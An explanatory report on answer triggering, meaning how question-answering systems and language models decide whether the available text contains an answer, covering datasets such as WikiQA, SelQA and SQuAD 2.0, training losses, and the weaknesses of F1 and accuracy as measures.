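# Answer triggering: how question-answering systems learn when not to answer

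## What answer triggering is

Answer triggering is the task of deciding whether the material available to a question-answering system contains a correct answer to a question, and returning an answer only if it does. *WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015) introduced the term for systems that pick a sentence from a fixed list.

A question-answering system is asked "Who wrote second Corinthians?" and may reply with either of two sentences from the opening of the Wikipedia article on that letter. These two sentences are its candidate set. One describes Second Corinthians as the eighth book of the New Testament, and the other names Paul the Apostle and "Timothy our brother" as the letter's writers. The system should return the one that names the writers.

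If we delete that sentence and ask again, only the sentence about the eighth book remains, and returning it would be a mistake. The correct output is no answer, because the system no longer has a sentence showing that Paul wrote the letter, even though he did.

To tell the two situations apart, a system usually gives each candidate a score, which should be higher the better the candidate answers the question. Yang and colleagues consider only the highest-scoring candidate and accept it if its score is above a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the Paul sentence scores 0.9, the eighth-book sentence scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5 (the numbers are invented). From the full set, the system returns the Paul sentence. In the reduced set, the highest score is 0.3, so the system returns no answer. Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi (2016) apply the same rule in *SelQA* and choose the threshold during development,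 before the final test.

The rule works only if the scores are reliable. The simplest scorer that Yang and colleagues tried counts how many of the question's content words also occur in the candidate. It fails on this example. The eighth-book sentence contains "second" and "Corinthians" and gets two points, while the Paul sentence contains only "wrote" and gets one, so the system ranks the wrong sentence first. The top score is two whether or not the Paul sentence is there, so no threshold can separate the set with an answer from the set without one.

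### Two steps and three errors

Yang and colleagues define the task as detecting whether the candidate set contains at least one correct answer and, if it does, selecting one. The threshold rule reverses these steps by selecting a top candidate first and then deciding whether it is good enough. Earlier work had mostly skipped detection because the standard test collection excluded every question that had no correct candidate. That made the problem easier than it is in practice, where a separate search component gathers the candidates and may not find the answer.

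With two steps there are three ways to go wrong:

| | Returns the right sentence | Returns a wrong sentence | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer among the candidates** | Correct | Error: wrong candidate | Error: needless silence |
| **No answer among the candidates** | Impossible | Error: answering when no answer exists | Correct |

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models that decline to answer, uses the same grid, so it applies well beyond sentence selection. A system can avoid returning wrong sentences by never answering, or avoid needless silence by always answering, so reducing one error tends to increase the other. Picking the wrong candidate when an answer exists is a different failure, because the system was right to answer but chose the wrong sentence. *Question-Answer Selection in User to User Marketplace Conversations*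 (2018) distinguishes this failure by scoring the decision to answer separately from the choice of sentence. A system that returns the eighth-book sentence from the full set gets credit for the decision but not for the choice.

Researchers have set up the task in several other ways. In the marketplace paper, the system divides probability among the real candidates and an extra one, "no suitable answer", which removes the need for a separate cut-off. Jurczyk and colleagues let the system select any number of sentences, including zero. *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean* (2023) keeps only the detection step, in which the system receives a question and a text and outputs 1 if the text allows an answer and 0 if it does not.

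### What it means for a question to have an answer

Whether a question is answerable depends on the material the answer must come from, and can change when that material changes.

A system that selects sentences can answer a question only if one of its candidate sentences contains the answer. Deleting one candidate sentence made "Who wrote second Corinthians?" unanswerable for such a system, although the rest of the Wikipedia article might well have answered it.

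Other systems read a whole passage and may combine several parts of it into an answer. They can be misled by a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the one fact needed. Wen and colleagues give the example of asking how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 when the text is the Wikipedia page on Soviet postage stamps, which doesn't include the figure.

In a wider sense, a question is unanswerable if nobody knows the answer. For example, nobody knows yet which country will host the 2050 Olympics, so a system can't find the answer by searching.

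The last body of material is the memory of a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece (a word or part of a word) from what comes before. It answers a question by predicting one piece after another. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Whatever facts the model can recall are spread through those numbers, so there is no list of entries to search to see whether a fact is missing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good replies. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers can also use it to teach a model when to decline to answer.

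A model may not have learned a fact even if many reference works contain it. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, who was a German film and theatre director. The question is clear and its answer is well documented, but his name is rare enough that a model may have learned little about him. By contrast, almost any language model could say without a passage that Paul wrote Second Corinthians. If it is given a passage that lacks the answer, a model told to answer only from the passage should decline, but a model without that instruction would be unhelpful if it declined.

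Language models also differ in how they decline to answer. The sentence selector gives no answer by default when no score passes the threshold, whereas a language model always produces a next word and declines only if it generates words such as "I don't know." A common remedy is to add a threshold to the language model. Developers give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right, and the system withholds answers that score below the threshold. They may compute the score from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or ask the model for a percentage. Wen and colleagues caution that confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether the question can be answered at all.

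### Reasons to abstain

A system abstains when it withholds a definite answer because it cannot give one reliably. Silence is one way to do this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of this ability, counts a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance, states uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. It groups the situations that call for abstention into six scenarios. The table has seven rows because it splits one scenario, "underspecified context", into missing evidence and a missing detail. All the examples come from *AbstentionBench*; this report adds the last column.

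| Reason | Example | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A passage on yearly events at the University of Chicago covers January, May and the summer; the question is about February | A passage that covers February |
| No known answer | "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" | Nothing at present |
| False premise | "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" | Nothing; the useful reply corrects the premise |
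| Missing detail in the context | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | The dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" | Which team "we" means |
| Outdated knowledge | The current audience score of a television series' latest season | A live look-up |
| Subjective question | "Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor?" | An agreed standard of innovation, which does not exist |

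"Underspecified context" is split because the remedies differ. A system could fetch another document about the university by itself, but only the owner can supply this particular dog's weight, so the best way to abstain is to ask the owner for it. The same goes for the basketball fan. The model lacks the television score because its training ended before the latest ratings came in, and a model that can search the web doesn't need to abstain.

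Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios overlap and leave some cases out. The February question, for example, could fit two of them. It presupposes that the university holds an event every February. The question has a false premise if there is no such event; otherwise, the passage lacks the evidence to answer it. Nobody could tell which is true from the passage alone, but the system can abstain correctly without knowing, by replying that the passage mentions no February event.

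### Refusing harmful requests

Assistants also decline some requests because the answer could be misused. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses matched pairs of requests that show how this differs from other reasons to decline. Asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is unclear because more than one film has that title, but asking about the 2006 film is clear. Asking who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* has no answer because there is no such novel, but the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* does. The third pair contrasts a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one for a tutorial on planning a week's meals. The lock-picking request is clear and has a correct answer, which the model may well know, so the objection is to what someone might do with that answer.

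A rough way to tell abstention from refusal is to ask whether more information would help. Knowing a film's year or a dog's weight can let the model answer instead of abstaining. More facts about locks would only improve the tutorial, giving the model more reason to refuse. OpenAI (2025) draws much the same distinction in its published rules for how its models should behave. It lists the model's own mistakes as one source of harm, which the model can reduce by expressing uncertainty, among other things. It lists harmful instructions as another source, and some of these call for refusal.

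Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both safety refusals and declining to answer because of uncertainty, while Kirichenko and colleagues leave safety refusals out of their test because they want to measure how models handle uncertainty. The narrower usage suits answer triggering better, because under the wider one, a model that refused every request about weapons could still get a respectable abstention score even if it made up an answer to every question about obscure novels.

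Declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds may, however, be partly the same process inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of several small language models during both kinds of refusal, and found a large shared component along with parts specific to each. Itai and colleagues also found sharing, though it was much weaker in their models. The two groups used different models and different questions, so the size of the overlap is still unclear. In one of Itai and colleagues' examples, a model at first hedged when asked who played a certain film character. After the researchers suppressed the signal associated with refusing harmful requests, it gave the name of an actress who does not exist. It seems that a developer who makes a model less prone to refuse on safety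 grounds could also make it more likely to invent answers.

### Why silence can be worth more than a guess

According to the Pirá paper, no system can answer everything its users ask unless the questions come from a fixed list. Users leave out details, word questions badly and ask about things the system's data doesn't cover. Designers therefore have to decide how a system should handle the questions it can't answer, and one argument for guessing is that a guess is sometimes right.

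The value of that depends on whether the user can tell a right guess from a wrong one. Someone who asks who wrote Second Corinthians and gets a sentence about the eighth book of the New Testament can see at once that it doesn't answer the question, and loses only a few seconds. A wrong answer to the Orwell question can be harder to spot. OLMo 7B Instruct, a small language model that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, generated an answer in which Orwell began *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* in 1938 and finished it in 1939, along with publication details. A reader who doesn't know that Mark Twain wrote the book has no warning that this is wrong, because the invented dates look like real ones.

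Guessing the dog's weight can do harm. At 5 mg per kilogram, a 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg. If a system assumes a weight without saying so, it will give a precise figure, and the owner, who asked because they couldn't do the calculation or wanted to be sure of it, is unlikely to notice the assumption. Asking for the weight takes only one more message. The system doesn't need further details to name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, so asking for them would only annoy the user.

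## Choosing a sentence or choosing none

"Who wrote second Corinthians?" comes from WikiQA, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built to measure how well systems choose an answer sentence or decide that there is none. To get questions that people had really asked, they used query logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing from May 2010 to July 2011. They kept queries that began with a word such as "what" or "how" or ended with a question mark, and removed those that weren't questions, such as the television title "how I met your mother". That left about 2% of all queries. They then sampled about 3,000 from those that at least five different people had typed and that had led to a click on a Wikipedia page.

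The candidates for each question are all the sentences in the summary at the top of the clicked page, nearly ten on average. Crowd workers first judged whether the summary answered the question. If it didn't, every sentence counted as wrong. If it did, the workers ticked each sentence that would answer the question by itself, assuming the reader knew what its pronouns referred to. Three workers judged each question. Other workers then checked the sentences the three had disagreed on, and the majority decided.

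The finished dataset has 3,047 questions, and 1,805 of them (59%) have no answer sentence, a high share given that people had clicked on these pages after typing these questions.

### Why earlier datasets left these questions out

Earlier datasets also had unanswerable questions, but their makers removed them. TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held its first question-answering contest in 1999, with 200 questions. According to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002), two of them did not count towards the final scores because the judges found that the document collection contained no answer. This is reasonable in a contest to find answers, since a question that no system can get right doesn't separate good systems from bad ones.

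By the contest's third year, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), a question in the main task might have no answer, and a system could return "NIL" if it found none. This was essentially answer triggering, though it wasn't called that. But QASent, which another group made from the TREC questions in 2007, became the standard dataset for selecting sentences, and it left out the unanswerable questions. Yih (2015), presenting WikiQA on behalf of its three authors, listed this omission among QASent's flaws.

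QASent was also flawed because it included only candidate sentences that shared a content word with the question. "Ultimately, the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule" answers "How did Seminole war end?" but shares no content word with it, so QASent would have left it out. In WikiQA, a fifth of the answer sentences share no content word with their question.

WikiQA was the only dataset for answer triggering until Jurczyk and colleagues made a larger one, SelQA, in 2016. They had no search logs, so they paid crowd workers to write 7,904 questions about sections of 486 Wikipedia articles. Half of the questions are rewordings of the other half that share fewer words with the answer. The researchers then used a search engine to find the five sections in all of English Wikipedia that best matched each question, and took every sentence in them as a candidate. The answer is among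 the candidates for 39% of the questions, nearly the same share as in WikiQA. Unlike in WikiQA, an answer is missing only when the search engine failed to find it, because every SelQA question has an answer somewhere in Wikipedia.

### Why ranking measures cannot score silence

Leaving out unanswerable questions also suited the measures researchers were using, which score a system by where it ranks the correct sentences. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses only the highest-ranked correct sentence. A question scores 1 if that sentence ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/3 if it ranks third, and MRR is the average score over all questions. Mean average precision (MAP) uses every correct sentence. For each one, researchers compute the share of correct sentences among those ranked at or above it, then average these shares for the question. If the correct sentences rank first and third, the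 shares are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. MAP is the mean of these averages over all questions.

MAP and MRR are calculated from the positions of correct sentences in the ranking, so they are undefined for a question that has none. They also depend only on the order of the candidates. If a system halved all its scores for one question, both measures would stay the same, even though the top score might fall below the threshold and the system would then return nothing.

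Yang and colleagues' best ranker combined a small neural network with counts of the words that question and candidate share. They added the length of the question as an extra input. All candidates for a question share this value, so it raises or lowers their scores together and cannot change their order. It therefore has no effect on MAP or MRR, but it effectively gave long and short questions different thresholds, and the system's score for answer triggering rose from 30.61 to 32.17.

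### Precision, recall and F1 for whole questions

The triggering score in that experiment is question-level F1, which Yang and colleagues proposed for the task. The system gets a question right if its top-scoring sentence is above the threshold and is one that the crowd workers marked as an answer. Precision is the share of right answers among the answers the system gave. Recall is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions that have an answer. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. In counts, this becomes:

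F1 = 2 × right answers / (answers given + answerable questions)

WikiQA's test set has 633 questions, of which 243 have an answer sentence. The best system of 2015 had a recall of 37.86%, so it answered 92 of those 243 correctly. Its precision was 27.96%, which means it gave 329 answers in total, and the 237 wrong ones outnumbered the right ones by more than two to one. Its F1 was therefore 2 × 92 / (329 + 243), or 32.17%.

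The F1 formula does not count questions that a system correctly leaves unanswered. A system that never answers handles all 390 unanswerable questions correctly, 62% of the test set, but its F1 is zero because it has no right answers. For a system that does answer, correctly leaving a question unanswered helps only by avoiding a wrong answer, which would add one to the denominator.

Precision and recall don't show how often the 2015 system was right to give no answer. It gave no answer to 304 questions, and it could have been right to do so for anywhere from 153 to all 304 of them. The number is 153 if all 237 of its wrong answers were to unanswerable questions, and 304 if it returned a wrong sentence for each of the 151 answerable questions that it didn't get right.

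### One threshold for every question

The systems of 2015 and 2016 worked in two steps. A model learned to rank the candidates, and the researchers then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a development set of 296 questions. Jurczyk and colleagues improved the ranking step by comparing grammar as well as words. For every word that a question and a candidate shared, their system checked whether the words grammatically attached to it in the two sentences also matched. This brought F1 on WikiQA to 36.65.

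Only 126 of the development questions have an answer, so a threshold chosen on the development set may not work well on new questions. The system that scored 36.65 on the test questions had scored 44.44 on the development questions, although these may also have been easier.

A single threshold also relies on a score of, say, 0.3 meaning the same thing for every question. Two examples in *Hierarchical Gated Recurrent Neural Tensor Network for Answer Triggering* (Li and Wu, 2017) show how this can fail. For "what is korean money called", one of the paper's models correctly ranked the sentence about the won first, with a score of 0.24. For "where to write to mother angelica", a question about an American nun, none of the candidates gives an address, but the same model gave 0.30 to a sentence that says who she is. Any threshold low enough to accept the right answer also accepts the wrong one.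 MRR doesn't capture this problem because it is 1 for the first question and undefined for the second.

Li and Wu also tested two rankers that had been among the best of their time. With a threshold added, the rankers reached F1 scores of 32.19 and 32.65, hardly better than the 2015 system. Li and Wu could not fully reproduce the rankers' published ranking scores, so the original implementations might have done somewhat better.

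Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving Answer Selection and Answer Triggering using Hard Negatives* that the trouble comes partly from how rankers learn. A common training method pairs a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question and penalises the model unless the right one scores higher by some margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2, and the model gives the right and wrong answers 0.4 and 0.1 for one question, and 0.9 and 0.6 for another. It incurs no penalty on either question. But the wrong answer to the second question outscores the right answer to the first, so no single threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

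Kumar and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which applies unless the right answer's score exceeds, by a margin, the score the wrong answer gets when paired with a different question. This pushes mismatched pairs below matched ones across all questions. The method depends on choosing difficult examples. From each batch of training data, they picked the wrong answer that the model rated highest for the question, then the other question for which the model rated that wrong answer highest. With both choices, F1 on SelQA was 53.21, against 50.89 for the best system of Jurczyk and colleagues. With random choices, it was 45.63.

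### A loss for the whole candidate set

A system can also be trained directly on the triggering decision. Zhao, Su and colleagues (2017) did this in *An End-to-End Deep Framework for Answer Triggering with a Novel Group-Level Objective*. Their system turns the question and each candidate into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small network computes a matching score between 0 and 1 from each pair. They fixed the threshold at 0.5 and trained the system to produce scores that fit it.

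Training adjusts the system's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Rankers usually compute the loss from single sentences or pairs of sentences. Zhao and colleagues compute it from the whole candidate set, which they call a group, with one term for each of the three errors a system can make. In the formulas below, m⁺ is the highest score of any correct sentence in the group and m⁻ is the highest score of any wrong one. The example has an unanswerable group, where the top score is 0.62, and an answerable group, where the best correct sentence scores 0.55 and the best wrong one scores 0.60.

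| Term | Error | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Answering when no answer exists | max(0, 0.3 − (0.5 − m⁻)) | 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42 |
| O2 | Needless silence | max(0, 0.2 − (m⁺ − 0.5)) | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| O3 | Wrong candidate | max(0, 0.5 − (m⁺ − m⁻)) | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |

O1 is an average over the unanswerable groups, and O2 and O3 are averages over the answerable ones. With one group of each kind, no averaging is necessary. The researchers weight O2 by 1.2 and O3 by 1.0, so the total is 0.42 + 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.55 = 1.15. They then add regularisation, a small penalty for large parameters.

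The numbers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 that begin the formulas are safety margins. In the example, O2 is above zero because the correct sentence, at 0.55, passes the threshold by less than 0.2. O3 is the largest term because the wrong sentence scores higher than the correct one and the system would return it. The loss is zero only when the top score in the unanswerable group is at most 0.2, the best correct sentence in the answerable group scores at least 0.7, and that sentence leads every wrong one by at least 0.5.

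On the WikiQA test set, the system reached a precision of 33.54% and a recall of 60.92%, for an F1 of 43.27. To test how much the loss design mattered, Zhao and colleagues also trained the same network with a naive loss. This loss has no O3, and its version of O2 uses the top score in an answerable group whether or not that sentence is correct. In the example, the top score is the wrong sentence's 0.60, so the naive term is 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.10. Training could reduce this term by raising the wrong sentence's score further. F1 with the naive loss was 35.07, about eight points lower.

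The group-level loss helped an older network much less. When Zhao and colleagues put the network from Yang and colleagues into their framework and trained all of it with the group-level loss, F1 was 35.03, compared with 32.17 for the 2015 pipeline. The new network with the naive loss also scored about 35, and only the new network with the group-level loss reached 43. The gain from training all parts together seems modest as well, since F1 was 33.42 when the older network learned its vectors beforehand, sentence by sentence, and the group-level loss trained only the later parts.

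A pipeline could also detect whether an answer exists before selecting a sentence. Multiple-instance learning, a family of methods for detection, learns to tell whether a group contains at least one item of a given kind. Zhao and colleagues tried two of these methods on WikiQA. Both predicted that no question had an answer, which is right for 62% of the test questions but gives an F1 of zero. The researchers suspect this happened partly because a large share of the training questions were unanswerable and partly because the inputs carried too little information about whether an answer existed.

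The full system also made errors. When asked which city hosted the convention that nominated Gerald Ford, it ranked the right sentence first but scored it only 0.134, so it gave no answer. The sentence names Kansas City but also describes Ford's narrow win over Ronald Reagan, and this extra detail may have lowered the score.

### Context, grammar and a "no answer" candidate

Most systems score each candidate independently. But WikiQA's candidates are consecutive sentences of one text, so Li and Wu's system also uses a sentence's neighbours to score it. The system turns each sentence into a vector, then processes the vectors in order, forwards and backwards. With this context, the score of the sentence about the won rose from 0.24 to 0.49, perhaps because the next sentences are also about Korean money. No sentence about Mother Angelica now scored above 0.06, so any threshold between 0.06 and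 0.49 handles both of their example questions correctly. Over the whole test set, F1 rose from 34.34 without context to 42.6 with it.

Gupta, Kohail and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *Combining Graph-based Dependency Features with Convolutional Neural Network for Answer Triggering*, made more use of grammar. They represented each sentence as a graph whose links show which word depends on which. They then measured how many changes would turn the question's graph into the candidate sentence's, how similar the two graphs are, and how much of the question's graph the candidate covers. Their neural network alone answered 504 test questions and got 117 right. With the grammatical measures added, it answered 269 and got 96 right. It gave 21 fewer right answers and 214 fewer wrong ones, and F1 rose from 31.33 to 37.50.

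*Question-Answer Selection in User to User Marketplace Conversations* describes a system that suggests replies to sellers on Carousell, an online marketplace, by picking a sentence from the product description. It decides when not to answer by scoring an extra candidate, "no suitable answer", instead of using a fixed threshold. Suppose a buyer asks what colours a cat tower comes in, and the system gives a raw score of 2 to the sentence about colours, 1 to a sentence about height and 1.5 to "no suitable answer" (the numbers are invented). The system raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, so the system suggests the sentence about colours. Without that sentence, "no suitable answer" would have the highest probability, about 0.62. The extra candidate's score can depend on the question and the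 description, so the score that a real sentence has to beat can differ from one question to the next.

The Carousell researchers reported three accuracy figures instead of F1. The system made the right choice, including the choice of no answer, in 71.0% of all cases. It picked the right sentence for 62.4% of the answerable questions, and it was right about whether an answer existed in 80.4% of cases. About 345,000 of the 935,000 examples have no answer. If the test set has the same mix, a system that never suggested anything would be right in 37% of cases. Under the same assumption, we can calculate how often each error occurred from the three accuracy figures, which we couldn't do from an F1 score. For answerable questions, the system returned a wrong sentence about 15% of the time and nothing about 23% of the time. For unanswerable ones, it correctly returned nothing about 86% of the time.

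The labels behind these figures are rough. The engineers could not read the encrypted chats, so a sentence counts as the answer if the seller's actual reply repeated a phrase from it.

### Better scores, more wrong answers

The calculation that gave 92 right answers for the 2015 system also works for later systems tested on WikiQA. The counts for Zhao and colleagues are approximate because of rounding. The fifth column gives the smallest and largest number of questions each system could have correctly left unanswered, given its published scores.

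| System | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Correct silences (of 390) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2015 | 329 | 92 | 237 | 153–304 | 32.17 |
| Jurczyk and colleagues, 2016 | 401 | 118 | 283 | 107–232 | 36.65 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2017 | 441 | 148 | 293 | 97–192 | 43.27 |
| Li and Wu, 2017 | 264 | 108 | 156 | 234–369 | 42.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2018 | 269 | 96 | 173 | 217–364 | 37.50 |

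Zhao and colleagues' system had the highest F1 but also gave the most wrong answers. It gave about 56 more right answers than the 2015 system and about 56 more wrong ones. Li and Wu's system had an F1 less than a point lower and gave only about half as many wrong answers. It also correctly gave no answer at least 234 times, compared with at most about 192 for Zhao and colleagues' system. Li and Wu's is probably the better system for anyone who wants to avoid wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues present their F1 of 37.50 as an advance, but they compared it only with results from 2015 and 2016, and both 2017 systems had scored higher.

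Another weakness of F1 as a measure of triggering is that a system can score well without ever declining to answer. On WikiQA's test set, a system that always answered, and ranked a correct sentence first whenever there was one, would give 243 right answers and 390 wrong ones, for an F1 of 55.5. That is well above every score in the table.

The score of the imaginary system, a perfect ranker that always picks a sentence, also depends on the share of answerable questions, which makes F1 hard to compare across datasets. In *Analysis of Wikipedia-based Corpora for Question Answering*, Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi (2018) took WikiQA questions that do have an answer and searched all of Wikipedia for the five best paragraphs for each. The known answer was missing from the results for 87.5% of the questions. A model trained on WikiQA scored an F1 of 13.33 on these new candidate sets, and one trained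 on SelQA scored 24.30. The imaginary system would score only about 22 here, so much of the drop from the scores in the table comes from the smaller share of answerable questions. Training on SelQA may have worked better because its candidates also came from a search engine.

Kumar and colleagues left WikiQA out of their tests in 2019 because results on it varied too much from run to run, probably because it is small, and nobody seems to have published a triggering score on it since. Ranking kept improving, and the system in *Reference-based Weak Supervision* (2021) put a correct sentence first for 90.1% of WikiQA's answerable questions. If it answered every question in the test set, it would get about 219 right and have an F1 of about 50, higher than that of any system in the table. A sensible threshold would presumably raise its F1 further.

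By then, much of the interest had shifted from lists of sentences to whole passages. *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean* links the growing interest in answer triggering with SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions to an existing set of questions about passages.

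## Judging whether a text contains the answer

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs each question with a paragraph from Wikipedia. A system answers by marking a span of consecutive words in the paragraph. In version 1.1, every paragraph contains the answer to its question, so a system could do well by picking the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it was an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs to create SQuAD 2.0.

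Crowd workers wrote the new questions. Each question had to mention things from the paragraph, so that a system couldn't reject it as off-topic. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, so a question asking for a company needed a paragraph that named one. One paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. A system that doesn't check for this will return "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

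SQuAD's F1, unlike WikiQA's question-level F1, compares the words of the system's answer with those of the correct answer, then averages the result over all questions. If the correct answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act" and the system returns "Protection Act", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. For an unanswerable question, giving no answer scores 1 and any answer scores 0. A system that never answers therefore gets 48.9% on the test set, where 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, but would get zero on WikiQA.

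The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, closer to the score for never answering than to the human score of 89.5. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they returned exactly the plausible wrong answer about half the time.

### A score for the empty answer

The systems in that test estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable, and abstained if that probability passed a threshold. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the language model of that name, instead treats "no answer" as another possible span and scores it against the rest.

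BERT processes the question and the paragraph together and turns each word into a vector. From each vector it computes two scores, one for the word as the start of the answer and one for the word as the end. The score of a span is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last. A 100-word paragraph has 5,050 possible spans, but the model needs only 200 word scores to rank them all.

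A special marker stands at the beginning of the input, before the question. During fine-tuning, the marker serves as the correct "span" for every unanswerable question, so the model learns to give it high scores when the paragraph lacks the answer. The marker's start and end scores add up to the score of the empty answer. The system answers only if

score of the best span − score of the empty answer > τ

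where τ is a threshold that the researchers chose to get the highest F1 on the development set. Here are two questions about the conservation paragraph, with invented scores:

| Question | Best span | Span score | Empty answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? | "the hunting of right and gray whales" | 5.1 + 4.6 = 9.7 | 2.4 + 2.1 = 4.5 | 5.2 |
| What was the name of the 1937 treaty? | "Bald Eagle Protection Act" | 4.0 + 3.6 = 7.6 | 3.5 + 3.3 = 6.8 | 0.8 |

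With τ at 0, the system answers both questions and gets the second wrong. With τ at 1, it answers the first and abstains on the second.

The empty answer's score depends on the question and the paragraph, as the score of "no suitable answer" did in the Carousell system. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) used an earlier, simpler design, in which the model learned a single score for the empty answer and compared the best span's score with it for every question. BERT scored 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0 four months after the dataset came out, which closed most of the gap to human performance.

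### A yes-or-no label

In *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean*, the system outputs only a yes-or-no label for whether a question is answerable. Annotators wrote the questions about scientific abstracts and United Nations reports, without deliberately making any unanswerable. Annotators later rated, from 1 to 5, whether each question made sense. The researchers labelled questions rated 4 or 5 as answerable and those rated 1 or 2 as unanswerable, and dropped the rest. These ratings are a rough substitute for answerability, because a question can make sense even when the text lacks the answer. The annotators had also recorded whether the text alone was enough to answer each question, which looks like a more direct label.

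Only 19 of the 198 test questions are unanswerable. A system that calls every question answerable scores 85.84, and none of the fine-tuned models did noticeably better. The researchers report that GPT3-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, did a little better, with 87.37 in English, but they seem to have compared two different measures. The 85.84 is an F1 score averaged over the two labels in proportion to their frequency, while the scores for GPT3-turbo and GPT-4 match accuracy to the second decimal. Always choosing "answerable" has an accuracy of 90.4%, higher than either GPT model's scores. If this reading is right, GPT3-turbo marked eight English questions as unanswerable and was right about one, roughly the same as picking eight at random.

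In a search conversation, the answer may also be spread over several passages. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, use a fine-tuned BERT model to estimate the probability that each sentence contains part of the answer. A passage's score is the highest probability among its sentences, and the system calls the question answerable if the mean score of the top three passages exceeds 0.25. If the best sentences in three passages get 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05, the mean is about 0.22 and the system abstains. If it instead used the highest passage score, with the researchers' threshold of 0.5 for that method, it would answer on the basis of one doubtful sentence.

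Averaging the scores across passages gave an accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 79.0% for taking the highest score. GPT-3.5, judging one passage at a time, reached 83.9%. However, 4,035 of the 4,539 sets of passages in the test contain an answer, so a system that labelled every set answerable would be right 88.9% of the time. The accuracy figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the method detects missing answers well.

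### When a search supplies the text

Many assistants now search a document collection or the web, add what they find to the question, and have a language model write the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a retrieved text as sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a text with a clear but wrong answer is still sufficient. A system can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer, but the test can't catch errors in the sources.

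The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to do the same after seeing one worked example. Its labels matched the human ones in 93% of cases. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched them in 81%. That method also requires the correct answer, which a system in use wouldn't have.

They then looked at how three leading models of 2024 had answered the same 115 questions. By the human labels, 63 of the texts were sufficient and 52 were not:

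| Model | Text | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

All three models abstained far more often when the text was insufficient, so they detected the difference. But Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers in more than a third of those cases. With so few questions, a difference of a few percentage points between models means little.

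On larger sets of questions, the models often answered correctly even when the text was insufficient. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient and 83.4% when it was sufficient. Some of the correct answers without sufficient text were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the text supplied one fact and the model supplied another from its training. For example, one text listed the actresses in a film, but the model had to recall which of them had appeared in the television series *Married... with Children*. The researchers had told the models to use only the search results, so under a strict reading, the models should have abstained on many of these questions.

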